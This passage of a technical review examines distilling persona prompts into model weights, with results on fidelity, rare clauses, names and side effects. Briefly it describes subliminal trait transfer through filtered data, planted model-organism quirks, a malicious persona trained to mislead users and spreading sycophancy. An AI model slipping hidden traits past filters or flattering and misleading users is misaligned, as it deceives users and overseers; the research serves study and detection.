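Here a_i is the log-likelihood of reply i under the prompted model, b_i is its log-likelihood under the other model, and ā is the average of the a_i. A value of −16.24 means that the squared differences between a_i and b_i add up to about 17 times the squared differences between a_i and ā. The caption may instead be reporting the squared correlation, which can never be lower than the coefficient of determination on the same data. Both of the caption's figures are higher, which is consistent with this. But Bhargava and colleagues don't explain the difference, and one pair of figures could be a mistake or come from another run.

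The choice matters more for the starting point than for the result, since both statistics are close to 1 after training. If 0.69 is a squared correlation, the likelihoods under the original model already rose and fell with those under the sad one, as expected for replies of different lengths. But the value of −16.24 shows that the two sets of numbers were still far apart.

Even with an R² of 0.96, the two models can assign quite different probabilities to the same reply. If the replies' log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 50 nats, which is plausible for a mix of short and long answers, the typical gap could be 10 nats per reply, a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Over 100 tokens, that averages 0.1 nats per token, which a reader might not notice in any one reply.

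### Instructions, worked examples and facts

Bhargava and colleagues repeated the procedure with several instruction prompts, each time collecting the teacher's answers to SQuAD questions. On held-out questions, the students performed within 8 percent of the prompted model. The questions were unrelated to the instruction prompts, which suggests that a developer doesn't always need distillation prompts written for the persona.

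The result also depended on how many of the teacher's next-token probabilities the student learned from. In one experiment, researchers prompted the teacher to reverse its input and varied how many of the most likely next tokens they included in the student's training. Below a certain number, the student did not carry the behavior over to new questions. The researchers suspect that a student trained on fewer probabilities per token needs more examples.

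The students came closer still with prompts that contained a few solved problems with the reasoning written out. The students had to solve new problems without those examples. On six benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, science and common sense, their accuracy was within 1.4 percent of the prompted model's, averaged over three training runs.

On ASDiv, one of the six benchmarks, that result is almost no evidence of a close copy. The worked examples improved the original model's score on this set of arithmetic word problems by only 0.2 percentage points, so before this training the model would already have been within 1.4 percent of the prompted one. The same gap would be strong evidence on a benchmark where the examples help a lot.

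A persona prompt usually also contains facts, such as a name or a life story. Bhargava and colleagues distilled two news items about the arrest and release of Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, and wrote 20 questions about them. The original model answered 5 percent correctly. With the first item in its prompt, it answered 65 percent correctly, and the student trained on that item answered 55 percent. The figures were 70 and 57.5 percent for the second item, and 80 and 77.5 percent for both items together.

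Each question is worth five points, so gaps of 10 or 12 points amount to two or three questions. The student also answered some questions that mentioned the news only indirectly. Another student, trained on news of a typhoon in Japan, advised a user there to take an umbrella. The equivalent for a persona would be a student that learned it grew up by the sea and used this detail when asked for holiday ideas.

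### How much of a persona prompt comes through

*Prompt Injection* (Choi, Jo and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few studies that distilled written personas, and it also reports how much of the prompt's effect survived. The researchers moved prompts into the weights of T5-base, a 220-million-parameter model. The title refers to this procedure, not to the attack now known by the same name.

The personas came from PERSONA-CHAT, a collection of conversations in which crowd workers played characters described in five short sentences. The personas average about 60 tokens and mostly contain facts about a person's life, so they have hardly any distinctive voice.

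A new persona comes with no conversations to train on, so Choi and colleagues had to produce the distillation prompts themselves. They did it in two steps:

1. They trained a generator on existing personas and their conversations, so that it could read a persona and write the kind of message a partner might send.
2. They had the generator write messages for a new persona, and these served as the distillation prompts.

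They tested the result on 100 conversations by measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 9 means the model is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among nine equally likely ones, so lower is better. The student had a perplexity of 9.82, between 8.83 for the model with the persona in its prompt and 11.01 for the model without it.

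To put such results on one scale, Choi and colleagues calculate the share of the prompt's effect that the student recovered:

score = (student − unprompted) / (prompted − unprompted)

For the personas this gives (9.82 − 11.01) / (8.83 − 11.01), or 0.546, so the trained model kept a little over half of the prompt's benefit. The exact share depends on the scale, since the same calculation with average log-likelihoods gives about 0.52.

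Distillation did much better than training on the persona's text alone. Training the model to fill in words hidden in the persona description scored only 0.07, and gradually hiding more words raised the score to 0.18. Learning to complete a persona's sentences, such as "I have two dogs", does not by itself teach a model to speak as that persona.

Choi and colleagues used the same distillation method on other kinds of prompts, and the distilled models kept anywhere from almost none to almost all of the prompt's effect. The first two rows of the table below use T5-base, and the last three use a 3-billion-parameter model.

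| What was in the prompt | Measure | Prompted | Unprompted | Student | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short persona | Perplexity (lower is better) | 8.83 | 11.01 | 9.82 | 55% |
| Layout of a database | Exact-match accuracy | 57.9 | 14.5 | 36.6 | 51% |
| Instruction: what a pronoun refers to | Accuracy | 63.6 | 44.0 | 63.3 | 98% |
| Instruction: choose the likelier cause or effect | Accuracy | 67.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 27% |
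| Instruction: whether one text implies another | Accuracy | 67.9 | 64.2 | 64.5 | 8% |

Choi and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last two rows to the distillation prompts. The generator wrote short chat messages and simple questions well enough but did poorly on inputs with several connected parts, so the student learned from messages that did not resemble the real ones. That is plausible, but the prompt improved accuracy by only 7.3 and 3.7 points in those two rows, so a small random difference in the student's score would change the percentage a lot.

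The 55 percent figure from the persona experiment is hard to generalize for three reasons. First, the teacher and student started from different weights. Choi and colleagues had trained the teacher on conversations with the personas shown and the student on conversations with the personas hidden, so part of the gap may reflect that earlier difference. Second, perplexity on conversations that people wrote measures how well a model predicts a human playing the character, and only indirectly measures how closely the student resembles its teacher. Third, the model was tiny by current standards.

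They also distilled a much longer persona, a Wikipedia article about Elon Musk of more than 13,000 tokens, into a larger version of T5. In a conversation they describe as cherry-picked, the student answered some questions in character, but there is no score to compare with the 55 percent for short personas.

### Making the persona weaker or stronger

If a student's persona is too weak or too strong, a developer can adjust it in several ways. The simplest is to stop training early, which produces what Bhargava and colleagues call a "half-baked" model. The sad student's negative sentiment rose smoothly during training, so a developer could save the model at any point and get an intermediate amount of sadness.

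They say that such a model writes moderately sad replies rather than switching between neutral and extremely sad ones. An average sentiment score can't show this, because a mix of neutral and very sad replies can have the same average. Checking the claim would require looking at the distribution of scores across individual replies. Comparing the half-trained student with a model prompted to be mildly sad would also be useful, since that is the behavior a developer would be trying to reproduce.

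Stopping training early seems riskier for facts. In preliminary experiments, Bhargava and colleagues found that half-trained models sometimes made up information related to the news item. A model trained on a persona with a detailed biography could have the same problem. For example, it might consistently say it has a sister but give her a different name each time.

To make a persona stronger than the prompt, Bhargava and colleagues distill the same prompt repeatedly. After the first round, they put the prompt in front of the student, which already has the persona in its weights, and treat this doubly sad model as the new teacher. The process can continue for as many rounds as the developer likes. In the limit, the teacher changes after every training step, a version they call prompt pursuit. In the notation of the first section, prompt pursuit replaces the original model P₀ in the training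 objective with the current student P̄, whose weights the training step treats as fixed:

KL( P̄(y | c, x) ‖ P(y | x) )

The ordinary objective reaches zero when the student matches the original prompted teacher, whereas this one reaches zero only when adding the prompt no longer changes what the model does. Because this objective doesn't refer to the original teacher, it doesn't keep the student from going past the original level of sadness.

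An invented example shows how quickly repeated rounds of prompting and training can amplify a behavior. Suppose the original model opens 20 percent of its replies with a gloomy word, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the sad prompt multiplies those odds by 16. The prompted model then has odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent, and a perfect student copies this. If the prompt has the same effect on that student, a second student trained on the resulting outputs has odds of 64 to 1 and opens gloomily 98.5 percent of the time. The third does so 99.9 percent of the time. Real prompts won't multiply the odds by a constant, but the direction is the same.

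Bhargava and colleagues report, as a preliminary result, that prompt pursuit raised accuracy on instruction-following tasks by 15 to 40 percent over the original prompted model. Higher accuracy is better on a task like reversing a sentence, where a reply is either right or wrong. A persona has no equivalent of perfect accuracy, and a student that is far more sarcastic than its prompted teacher has a serious fidelity problem even if a judge gives it the top score for sarcasm.

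Prompt pursuit may also be unstable. Ye and colleagues tried a similar arrangement, in which the same model was both teacher and student and changed throughout training, and compared it with their usual method, which freezes the teacher's weights. With a medical system prompt, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model reached 50.0 percent accuracy with the changing teacher and 56.8 percent with the frozen one. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model reached 18.8 percent with the changing teacher and 53.9 percent with the frozen one. They report that training with the changing teacher sometimes diverged after a number of steps. Their on-policy loss differs from that of Bhargava and colleagues, so these results suggest a risk for prompt pursuit but don't show that it fails.

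A third way to change the strength needs no further training at all. If the developer trained an adapter, the student's weights are the original weights W₀ plus a change ΔW, and one can multiply the change by any factor α before adding it:

W = W₀ + α ΔW

A factor of 1 gives the student as trained, and 0 gives the original model. A factor of 0.5 should weaken the persona and 1.5 should exaggerate it. *Persona Cartography* found that the trait from each of its personality adapters in Llama 3.1 8B grew or shrank with the factor, and that a negative factor pushed it in the opposite direction. With five trait adapters active, knowledge scores held up fairly well until the factors added up to about 2, but the scores were much more likely to fall beyond that.

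A developer could use this to correct a student that expresses the trait too strongly or too weakly, by measuring the trait on held-out messages and adjusting α until the average score matched the teacher's. But this corrects only the average. In the earlier example, the student scores 2.5 for humor on both small talk and bereavement, while its teacher scores 4 and 1. A larger factor would make the student more humorous about bereavement, and a smaller one would make it less humorous in small talk. Raising α also amplifies everything else the adapter learned in training, including habits the persona prompt didn't specify.

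### Students that score higher than their teachers

A student can also surpass its teacher after a single ordinary round of distillation, as happened in all six system-prompt experiments that Ye and colleagues ran. The prompts were for two tasks. One prompt cast the model as a "knowledgeable and analytical assistant" for medicine and was meant for MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The other gave guidelines for judging whether a text was offensive or hateful. Both mainly describe a task and give the model little character. For each task, the students trained on questions from the same data set as the 500 test questions, so the test messages were like those used in training.

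The table shows accuracy in percent. In every row the teacher is the same size as the student.

| Task | Model | Unprompted | Prompted | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical | Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical | Qwen 2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
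| Safety | Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety | Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

In the first row, the system prompt raised Llama's accuracy by 3.8 points and ordinary distillation raised it by 6.8. By Choi and colleagues' formula, the student recovered 179 percent of the prompt's effect.

In other experiments, Ye and colleagues gave the teacher a prompt containing notes that a model had written while solving mathematics problems or playing simple games. The students again beat the models that had the notes in their prompts. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the students seeing problems in training that the original model had not seen, which gave them an additional learning signal. They don't explain the result with system prompts.

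The same explanation could apply there, at least in part. A student model trained on medical questions practiced on about 6,400 of them (50 training steps of 128 questions), while the prompted model had only a paragraph of advice. But the student never saw the correct answers during training, only the teacher's choices and explanations, so it is not obvious where better medical judgment would come from.

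Some of the gain may come from answering in the required format more often, rather than from recognizing hate speech better. The unprompted Llama 3.2 3B scored 30.7 percent on the safety task, where random yes-or-no answers would score 50, so it probably often failed to answer in the required format. If the prompt fixed this in most replies and thousands of training examples fixed it in nearly all of them, the student would outscore its teacher without being any better at recognizing hate speech.

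The way Ye and colleagues chose which results to report also favors the students. They saved a copy of each student every two steps and averaged the test accuracy of the three best copies. They had no comparable set of versions to choose from for the prompted and unprompted models. In the first row, some of the student's 3-point lead over its teacher (15 questions out of 500) could come from this selection. The lead of almost 14 points for Llama 3.2 3B on the safety task is too large to explain that way.

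Whatever the cause, the higher score means the student does not match the teacher exactly. If the student gave every answer the same probability as the teacher, the two would have the same expected accuracy. A true lead of 3 points therefore means the models differ on at least 3 answers in every 100, and possibly on many more.

A developer of a medical chatbot would welcome those extra points, but they could be unwelcome when the goal is to reproduce a persona. One of the personas that Maiya and colleagues trained is a timid, over-apologetic assistant that downplays its own skills. If the prompted model hedges so much on exam questions that it loses marks, a student that answers them briskly and correctly will score higher but reproduce the persona less faithfully.

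### Does a prompted model overact?

*Open Character Training* compared the coherence of character-trained and prompted models. Averaged over the 11 personas, the character-trained model won 89.2 percent of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B, 93.4 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B and 56.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B.

One possible explanation is that prompted models overact. A model with ten statements about its humor at the top of its context may try to demonstrate all of them in each reply and lose track of what the user asked. Maiya and colleagues give this some support. Their impression was that prompted Gemma played its personas more realistically and with less exaggeration than prompted Llama or Qwen, and they think this is why Gemma's comparison came out nearly even. Gemma's 56.5 percent is about one standard error (6.2 points) from a tie.

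That note is anecdotal, and the judge was choosing the more coherent reply, which could still be the more exaggerated one. The judge's possible bias toward GLM's style may also have helped the trained models. Scoring the strength of each trait in both sets of replies would test the idea more directly. If overacting explains the result, the prompted versions of Llama and Qwen should show much stronger traits than their trained versions, and the difference should be small for Gemma.

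Model size doesn't seem to explain the overacting, since Gemma is the smallest of the three. Prompting can't be the whole cause either, because GLM 4.5 Air was also given a persona prompt when it wrote the students' training answers, and the students were more coherent than the prompted small models. A larger model may be better at playing a persona without exaggerating it.

The comparison also mixes the effects of two training stages. Maiya and colleagues compared their final models with versions trained only on GLM's answers, before training on the self-reflections and self-interactions. The final models won 77.0 percent of those comparisons for Llama, 75.4 percent for Qwen and 87.9 percent for Gemma. The paper doesn't report how the partly trained versions did against the prompted models, but the Elo model allows a rough estimate. For Gemma, the final model only narrowly beat the prompted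 model, so the prompted model would beat the partly trained version about 85 percent of the time. For Llama and Qwen, the partly trained version would still beat the prompted model, about 71 and 82 percent of the time.

The estimate assumes that a single number can describe each model's coherence across 11 very different personas, which may not be true. If the estimate is roughly right, imitating the teacher's answers made two of the models more coherent than their prompted versions and made Gemma less coherent. Later training on Gemma's own writing brought its coherence back to about its prompted level.

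## Where does the persona fail to appear?

Most of the experiments so far tested students on messages like the ones they trained on. On some of the other messages users send, the student may lack a trait that the prompted teacher would show. This under-generalization occurs because the training objective covers only the distillation prompts. If none of those prompts brings out a behavior, the student can learn it only by generalizing from other examples.

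### How many examples a rare clause gets

The clauses of a persona prompt differ in how often they matter. An instruction to be sarcastic affects almost every reply, while a line about the character's home town affects very few. Suppose a clause changes the teacher's reply to 1 message in 2,000, and the developer collects 5,000 distillation prompts at random from similar traffic. On average, 5,000/2,000 = 2.5 of them will involve the clause. The chance that none of them does is

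(1 − 1/2,000)^5,000 ≈ e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percent, and the chance of one example at most is about 29 percent. If the persona prompt has ten clauses this rare, and they come up independently, the chance that at least one has no example at all is about 58 percent.

A few examples may not be enough either. Suppose the clause matters in one of every 2,000 messages, and the student ignores it completely, adding 20 nats of divergence to each of those replies. The average loss rises by only 20/2,000 = 0.01 nats per reply. A developer watching the average loss would not notice, and a tiny improvement in the student's everyday phrasing would lower the loss just as much as learning the clause.

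Some traits can transfer without any relevant examples. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which a system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues number sequences or chess games, and a filter removes any output that refers to owls. The student starts from the same model as the teacher and trains on the remaining outputs. In the original experiments, by Cloud, Le and colleagues, the student still acquired the teacher's traits. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) uses a similar design with preferences for animals and plants, and concludes that more of this unrelated data can make the trait easier to detect.

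These results limit the coverage argument, but probably only for broad dispositions. A teacher's love of owls may shift its probabilities a little on every input, leaving a trace even in a list of numbers. But there is no obvious reason a rule about refunds would affect a chess game.

### Conditions and prohibitions

When a prompt contains a conditional instruction, the student has to learn both the behavior and when it applies. Suppose the prompt tells the teacher to give a certain address when a user asks about refunds. The student can learn the address from refund questions, but to learn the limits of the condition it also needs near misses, such as a question about exchanging a product, which the teacher answers without giving the address.

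Bhargava and colleagues distilled instructions using unrelated trivia questions. These questions can demonstrate an instruction such as reversing the input, which applies to every message, but they would contain almost no examples of a refund rule.

Prohibitions are harder to learn because they don't change the teacher's answers to most messages. If a prompt forbids the teacher to recommend a competitor's product, for example, its answer to an algebra question is the same with or without that clause. The student can learn the rule only from messages where the teacher would otherwise have recommended such a product.

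Even on those messages, the ordinary objective penalizes the student only lightly for sometimes doing what the teacher almost never does. If the student breaks the rule against naming competitors in 2 percent of its replies to shopping questions, the divergence at that choice is only about 0.02 nats.

Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence makes the remaining violations more expensive. If the teacher gives the competitor a probability of one in a million, the same student has a divergence of

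0.02 × ln(0.02/0.000001) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.999999) ≈ 0.18 nats

which is about nine times as much. The swapped version therefore suits prohibitions better, although it has a weakness with rare names.

A student can also copy the wording of a refusal without learning when to refuse. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), a general argument about distillation, makes this point about safety training, where the boundary between appropriate and excessive refusal matters more than the style. A persona's prohibitions likewise need to be tested with both messages the persona should refuse and messages it should answer.

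### Names, makers and life stories

Facts in a persona prompt, such as a name, a maker or a childhood, come up only when a message touches on them. The prompted teacher can read a fact from the prompt when it is relevant, but the student must have stored it during training.

The closest test of whether a model retains a persona's biography is the news experiment by Bhargava and colleagues, which used 20 questions about Durov's arrest and release. By the formula of Choi and colleagues, the student models recovered 83 percent of the prompt's effect for the first news item, 81 percent for the second and 97 percent for both together. People would still notice in conversation if a character forgot a sixth of its biography. The news items were also only a sentence or two long, and a life story has many more facts to fit into the same training examples.

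Correcting a fact can also be difficult. In a preliminary investigation, Bhargava and colleagues distilled two contradictory news items in sequence, one in which Joe Biden stayed in the presidential race and one in which he dropped out. The order affected the resulting model more than it did for unrelated items. If a developer renames a character by distilling a new prompt on top of the old one, tests should therefore check for both the old and new names.

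Another problem with the name and maker is that the model already learned answers to those questions in earlier training. Even without distillation, those answers can be unstable. *STEMMA* (2026) tests whether adversarial questioning makes language models misstate who they are. When a model claimed to come from another organization, it usually named a well-known one, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A distilled student that has learned its new identity poorly could give its old name or claim to come from one of these organizations.

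### Learning to say "EdgeRunner AI"

On-policy training, where the student writes the replies it is trained on, can fail completely to teach a model a new name. In *EDGE-OPD*, Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026) tried to distill a one-paragraph prompt into Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that served as both teacher and student. The prompt names the assistant EdgeRunner AI, credits its design to a research team of that name, and instructs it to always use the name when asked who it is.

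The original model almost never calls itself EdgeRunner AI. Lazaridis and colleagues update the student only on the tokens it has sampled, using the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities for each token. If the student produces the name once in a million replies, 10,000 training replies have about a 1 percent chance of containing it. Training can make "Nemotron" less likely, because the teacher gives that answer a low probability, but it can't reinforce "EdgeRunner" if the student never produces it.

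Comparing all possible next tokens, instead of only the sampled one, would not help much under the swapped KL divergence. Suppose the student has written "I am", and the teacher gives the new name a probability of 99 percent while the student gives it one in a million. Under the ordinary objective, the push on the name's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is the difference between those two probabilities, about 0.99. The swapped objective multiplies the push on each token by the student's probability for it, which makes the push on the name tens of thousands of times weaker. Ye and colleagues also compare only the student's most likely tokens, which could exclude the name.

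Lazaridis and colleagues solve this with guided rollouts. For half of the training replies, they put the persona paragraph in the student's prompt so that the student introduces itself as EdgeRunner AI. They then remove the paragraph and train the student to make the same tokens more likely without it. The paragraph stays in the teacher's prompt throughout.

They also tried training on only some of the tokens. For each token y_t in a reply to message x, they calculate

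e_t = log P₀(y_t | c, x, y_<t) − log P₀(y_t | x, y_<t)

where c is the paragraph and P₀ is the teacher. A positive value means that the paragraph made the token more likely. The full method, EDGE-OPD, trains only on tokens with positive values and adds a penalty, or anchor, that keeps the student close to the original model.

The table shows how often the student gave the right name when asked directly who it was. The ranges cover two versions of the experiment, with the paragraph either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message.

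| Training method | Paragraph in half of the practice replies | Names itself EdgeRunner AI |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0% |
| All tokens | No | 0% |
| All tokens, weighted by e_t | No | 0% |
| All tokens | Yes | 56–67% |
| All tokens, weighted by e_t | Yes | 63% |
| Tokens with positive e_t | Yes | 54–58% |
| Tokens with positive e_t, plus anchor | Yes | 52–56% |

Guided rollouts raised the rate, but selecting tokens did not. The selection did show which tokens carry the name. In a separate comparison, a student trained on the positive tokens gave the right name 50 percent of the time, while students trained on the negative tokens or on those with values near zero never did.

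The differences among the guided methods are too small to rank them. The published rates are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests four samples for each of the 12 questions, although Lazaridis and colleagues describe five. With 48 replies, a rate of 60 percent has a standard error of about 7 points. The table also gives the result for each method's best saved version, and several experiments were run once.

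Lazaridis and colleagues don't report how often the prompted teacher uses the name. If it always does, as the paragraph requires, the student recovered between half and two-thirds of the behavior. They also didn't train a student in the ordinary way, on replies written by the teacher. Those replies would contain the name from the start, so that method might do as well or better on this test.

A second test adds 12 ordinary questions, such as the capital of France, to 12 identity questions. The guided students reportedly name themselves 50 to 69 percent of the time. If these figures cover all 24 questions, the student at 69 percent must have named itself in at least 38 percent of its replies to the ordinary ones. But according to one caption, results from this test cover only the identity questions, so it is unclear how often the students named themselves on the ordinary ones.

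*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also uses on-policy distillation, with a list of character traits in the teacher's system prompt but not in the student's. Its character is named after the model family, and a student is likely to produce that name without help. A developer using on-policy training to teach a wholly new name would need something like guided rollouts or a first round of ordinary distillation.

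### Inputs of another kind

Most persona experiments use short English chat messages. Maiya and colleagues, for example, tested whether models stayed in character on 500 prompts from a collection of English conversations. No study appears to have compared a distilled persona with its prompted teacher on code, mathematics, other languages, long documents or hidden reasoning. Some studies distill prompts for agents that use tools, including the loyalty prompt in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, but that prompt sets a rule of conduct and gives the model little personality. The evidence on unfamiliar inputs is therefore indirect.

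The most systematic evidence comes from *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers showing a single trait, either unsafe advice or sycophancy. The training questions came from one topic, and an LLM judge measured how often the trait appeared on that topic and on others. The study used an existing data set, without a prompted teacher.

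Across models and training settings, the two rates followed a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(rate on new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on training topic)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 98 percent becomes about 2. The slope β measures how much of a gain on the training topic carries over to other topics. In an invented example with α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50 percent of the time gives unsafe home-repair advice 31 percent of the time. At a medical rate of 90 percent, the home-repair rate is 56 percent, and at 98 percent it is only 70 percent.

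Unsafe advice carried over only partly to topics outside the training data. Sycophancy carried over almost completely. Models trained on legal questions were sycophantic at similar rates on those questions and on finance, security and sports. This suggests that a student trained on a persona with several traits could carry some of them to new topics while others weaken.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that adjusting the usual settings, such as adapter size, did not change the slope for unsafe advice much. Updating only three consecutive layers had a larger effect. The slope was generally steeper when the three layers were early ones and shallower when they were late ones, so a developer who restricts a persona's training to the last layers risks a weaker persona on new topics.

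A trained model that shows the persona less often on a new topic may still be faithful to the prompted model. A model prompted to give unsafe advice might also give it less often about home repairs than about medicine, and an exact copy would reproduce that difference. The trained model's rates alone show how far the trait spreads, but judging fidelity requires comparing them with the prompted model's rates on the same topics.

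Maiya and colleagues' benchmarks have the same limitation, but they do show that a persona can affect a model's answers to inputs very unlike chat. The malicious persona's training answers included subtly wrong replies to general questions. The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice tests and scored the probabilities of the possible answers, so the models didn't write anything. The table shows the change in accuracy after training, in percentage points.

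| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −11.8 | −19.1 | −8.1 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | −17.3 | −6.3 | −9.7 |
| MMLU (broad factual knowledge) | −13.5 | −0.6 | −3.8 |

All three models became less accurate on questions about misconceptions, but on MMLU only Llama changed by much more than the margin of error. The trained persona may not affect Qwen's MMLU answers, or a prompted Qwen may also answer such questions correctly while misleading users in conversation. Some of the drop on misconceptions is also unrelated to malice, because Qwen lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA when the researchers trained it to be loving or to put humanity first.

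Distillation can spread formatting habits to tasks that its prompts don't cover. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a round of training hurt a model's performance on six benchmarks, partly because the model lost useful conventions for its answers. The developers then distilled from an earlier version of the model, using about 30,000 prompts that were all mathematics or multiple-choice questions. This recovered 81 percent of the lost performance overall and 74 to 99 percent on tasks that require extracting an answer from a text, although no distillation prompt asked for extraction. The distillation loss weighted both directions of the KL divergence equally, one to restore forms the teacher still used and the other to suppress forms it rejected.

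That is encouraging for stylistic traits, but the student was relearning conventions it had recently lost, and no persona was involved. A character the model never had could be harder to spread to new tasks.

After distilling notes on mathematics into Qwen3-8B, Ye and colleagues did test their students on a task unlike the training data, but to see whether they could still follow precise instructions about their answers. Training did little harm to this ability. The score fell from 81.3 percent to 80.4 percent with ordinary distillation and to 80.8 percent with on-policy distillation. The test doesn't measure whether the notes' influence extended to the new task, and the paper gives no score for the model with the notes in its prompt.

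In some domains, the teacher's behavior is hard to predict. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) examines prompted personas in code generation, where a persona can affect a model's willingness to do the task as well as its style and accuracy, and these effects vary by model. If a teacher prompted to act as a librarian refuses to write code, a student that writes it has under-generalized, although most users would prefer the student's response. Evaluators therefore need to run the teacher on the same coding tasks before they can judge the student's fidelity.

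Some models write hidden reasoning before their answer. Maiya and colleagues left the teacher's reasoning out of the training set, so a student trained this way would have no examples of how the character reasons. It could work through a problem as the ordinary assistant and adopt the persona only in its answer.

### The prompt that the student keeps

A student can also lose its persona when the text before the user's message changes. This matters most for methods such as *OSPD*, where the student keeps a short summary of the character. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B to show four behaviors, such as sycophancy or mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts. They then measured each behavior under its training prompt and under others.

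Narrowness is the behavior's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. For goblins learned under a playful prompt, it was about 62 points, so most of the behavior disappeared when the prompt changed. Behavior learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" also appeared widely under other prompts.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a default persona that influences the model under every prompt. They argue that training under a prompt that barely shifts the model away from this persona alters the persona itself, so the behavior spreads, while training under a prompt that shifts it further has a more local effect. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. This distance correlated with how narrow the learned behavior was, at 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

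On this account, a student trained with no system prompt should carry its persona into many contexts, because the training changes the default. A student trained with a vivid character summary is more likely to lose the persona when the summary is missing. The experiments used single behaviors and ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of a full persona would persist.

### Choosing the distillation prompts

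The simplest remedy for rare clauses is to write prompts that bring them out. Maiya and colleagues wrote several prompts by hand for each clause in a persona's constitution, then had Llama 3.3 70B use these to generate a longer and more varied list. They combined the list with LIMA, a general data set of questions and instructions. They report that the targeted prompts greatly reduced the number of examples the student needed to learn the persona, but they give no figures.

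The earlier calculation shows why this would help. Suppose a developer with 5,000 prompts and 20 rare clauses writes 100 prompts for each clause and draws the other 3,000 from ordinary traffic. A clause that matters for 1 message in 2,000 then has about 101 examples instead of 2.5. Its share of the training data rises from 0.05 percent to 2 percent, so ignoring it adds 40 times as much to the student's training loss.

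Targeted prompts also need to be mixed with general ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), researchers gave models known quirks, including one about Italian food, to test methods for detecting them. They trained some student models only on the teacher's answers to prompts related to the quirk's trigger, and others on its answers to an equal mix of those and general prompts. For a persona with conditional clauses, the general prompts would supply examples where the teacher doesn't show the conditional behavior.

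Questions about the character itself are another gap, since users rarely ask an assistant for its life story or its deepest values. Maiya and colleagues addressed this by training on self-reflections generated after distillation, because such text describes the persona in detail and was unlikely to appear in the first stage of training. This made the models better at staying in character, including after an out-of-character first reply. However, it added 12,000 texts, so some of the gain may come from the amount of training rather than the subject matter.

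Targeted prompts can cover every clause of a persona and still miss combinations of clauses. Ten traits form 45 pairs, and a prompted model has to balance two traits when a message brings out both, such as when a grieving user asks a sarcastic but caring assistant for advice. The number of possible situations grows much faster if the developer also varies the language, task and input length. A practical compromise is to write prompts for every clause, add the combinations most likely to cause trouble, and compare the trained model with the prompted one on a separate set of messages for each clause.

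## Where does the persona appear when the prompted model would have held it back?

A student that has learned every trait of its persona can still show a trait too often, or pick up changes that the persona prompt never caused. Suppose a company prompts a model to be a cheerful, agreeable cooking assistant and then distills that prompt. The student could over-generalize in three ways:

- It shows the persona on inputs that do not call for it. When a user asks for a spreadsheet formula, the teacher just gives it, while the student adds a joke about soufflés.
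- Its other traits move too. The teacher corrects a user who thinks raw kidney beans are safe to eat, while the student agrees with the user.
- It loses an ability. The student answers chemistry questions less accurately than the teacher.

Training is at fault only if the prompted teacher behaves better. If the teacher also jokes about soufflés over a spreadsheet, the student is a faithful copy of a poor prompt. To separate the two, write B for the original model's score on some measure, T for the prompted teacher's score and S for the student's:

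S − B = (T − B) + (S − T)

The total change from training, S − B, has two parts. T − B is the effect of the prompt, which an exact copy would reproduce, and S − T is the spillover that training added. Suppose the original model (B) agrees with false claims 10 percent of the time, the teacher (T) 25 percent and the student (S) 40 percent. Training raised the rate by 30 points, and 15 of those points are spillover. Most published tests of side effects measure S and B but not T, so they can't separate spillover from the effect of the prompt.

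### Traits that move together

*Persona Cartography*, the study of scalable adapters for the Big Five traits, gives the most detailed picture of how training one trait shifts others. It trained ten adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, one to raise and one to lower each trait, with GLM 4.5 Air as the teacher. Each adapter had a short constitution saying that the assistant is high or low in one trait and does not vary on the other four.

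Maiya and colleagues used the student's own answer as the rejected one in each training pair, so their students learned to sound like GLM as well as to show the persona. *Persona Cartography* instead used GLM for both answers, which removes much of the style difference between the two models from the training signal. The paper reports that this reduced the correlations between traits.

The adapters also moved traits they were not meant to change. When the researchers combined an adapter that lowers conscientiousness with one that raises extraversion, each of those traits ended up close to where its own adapter alone would have put it. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

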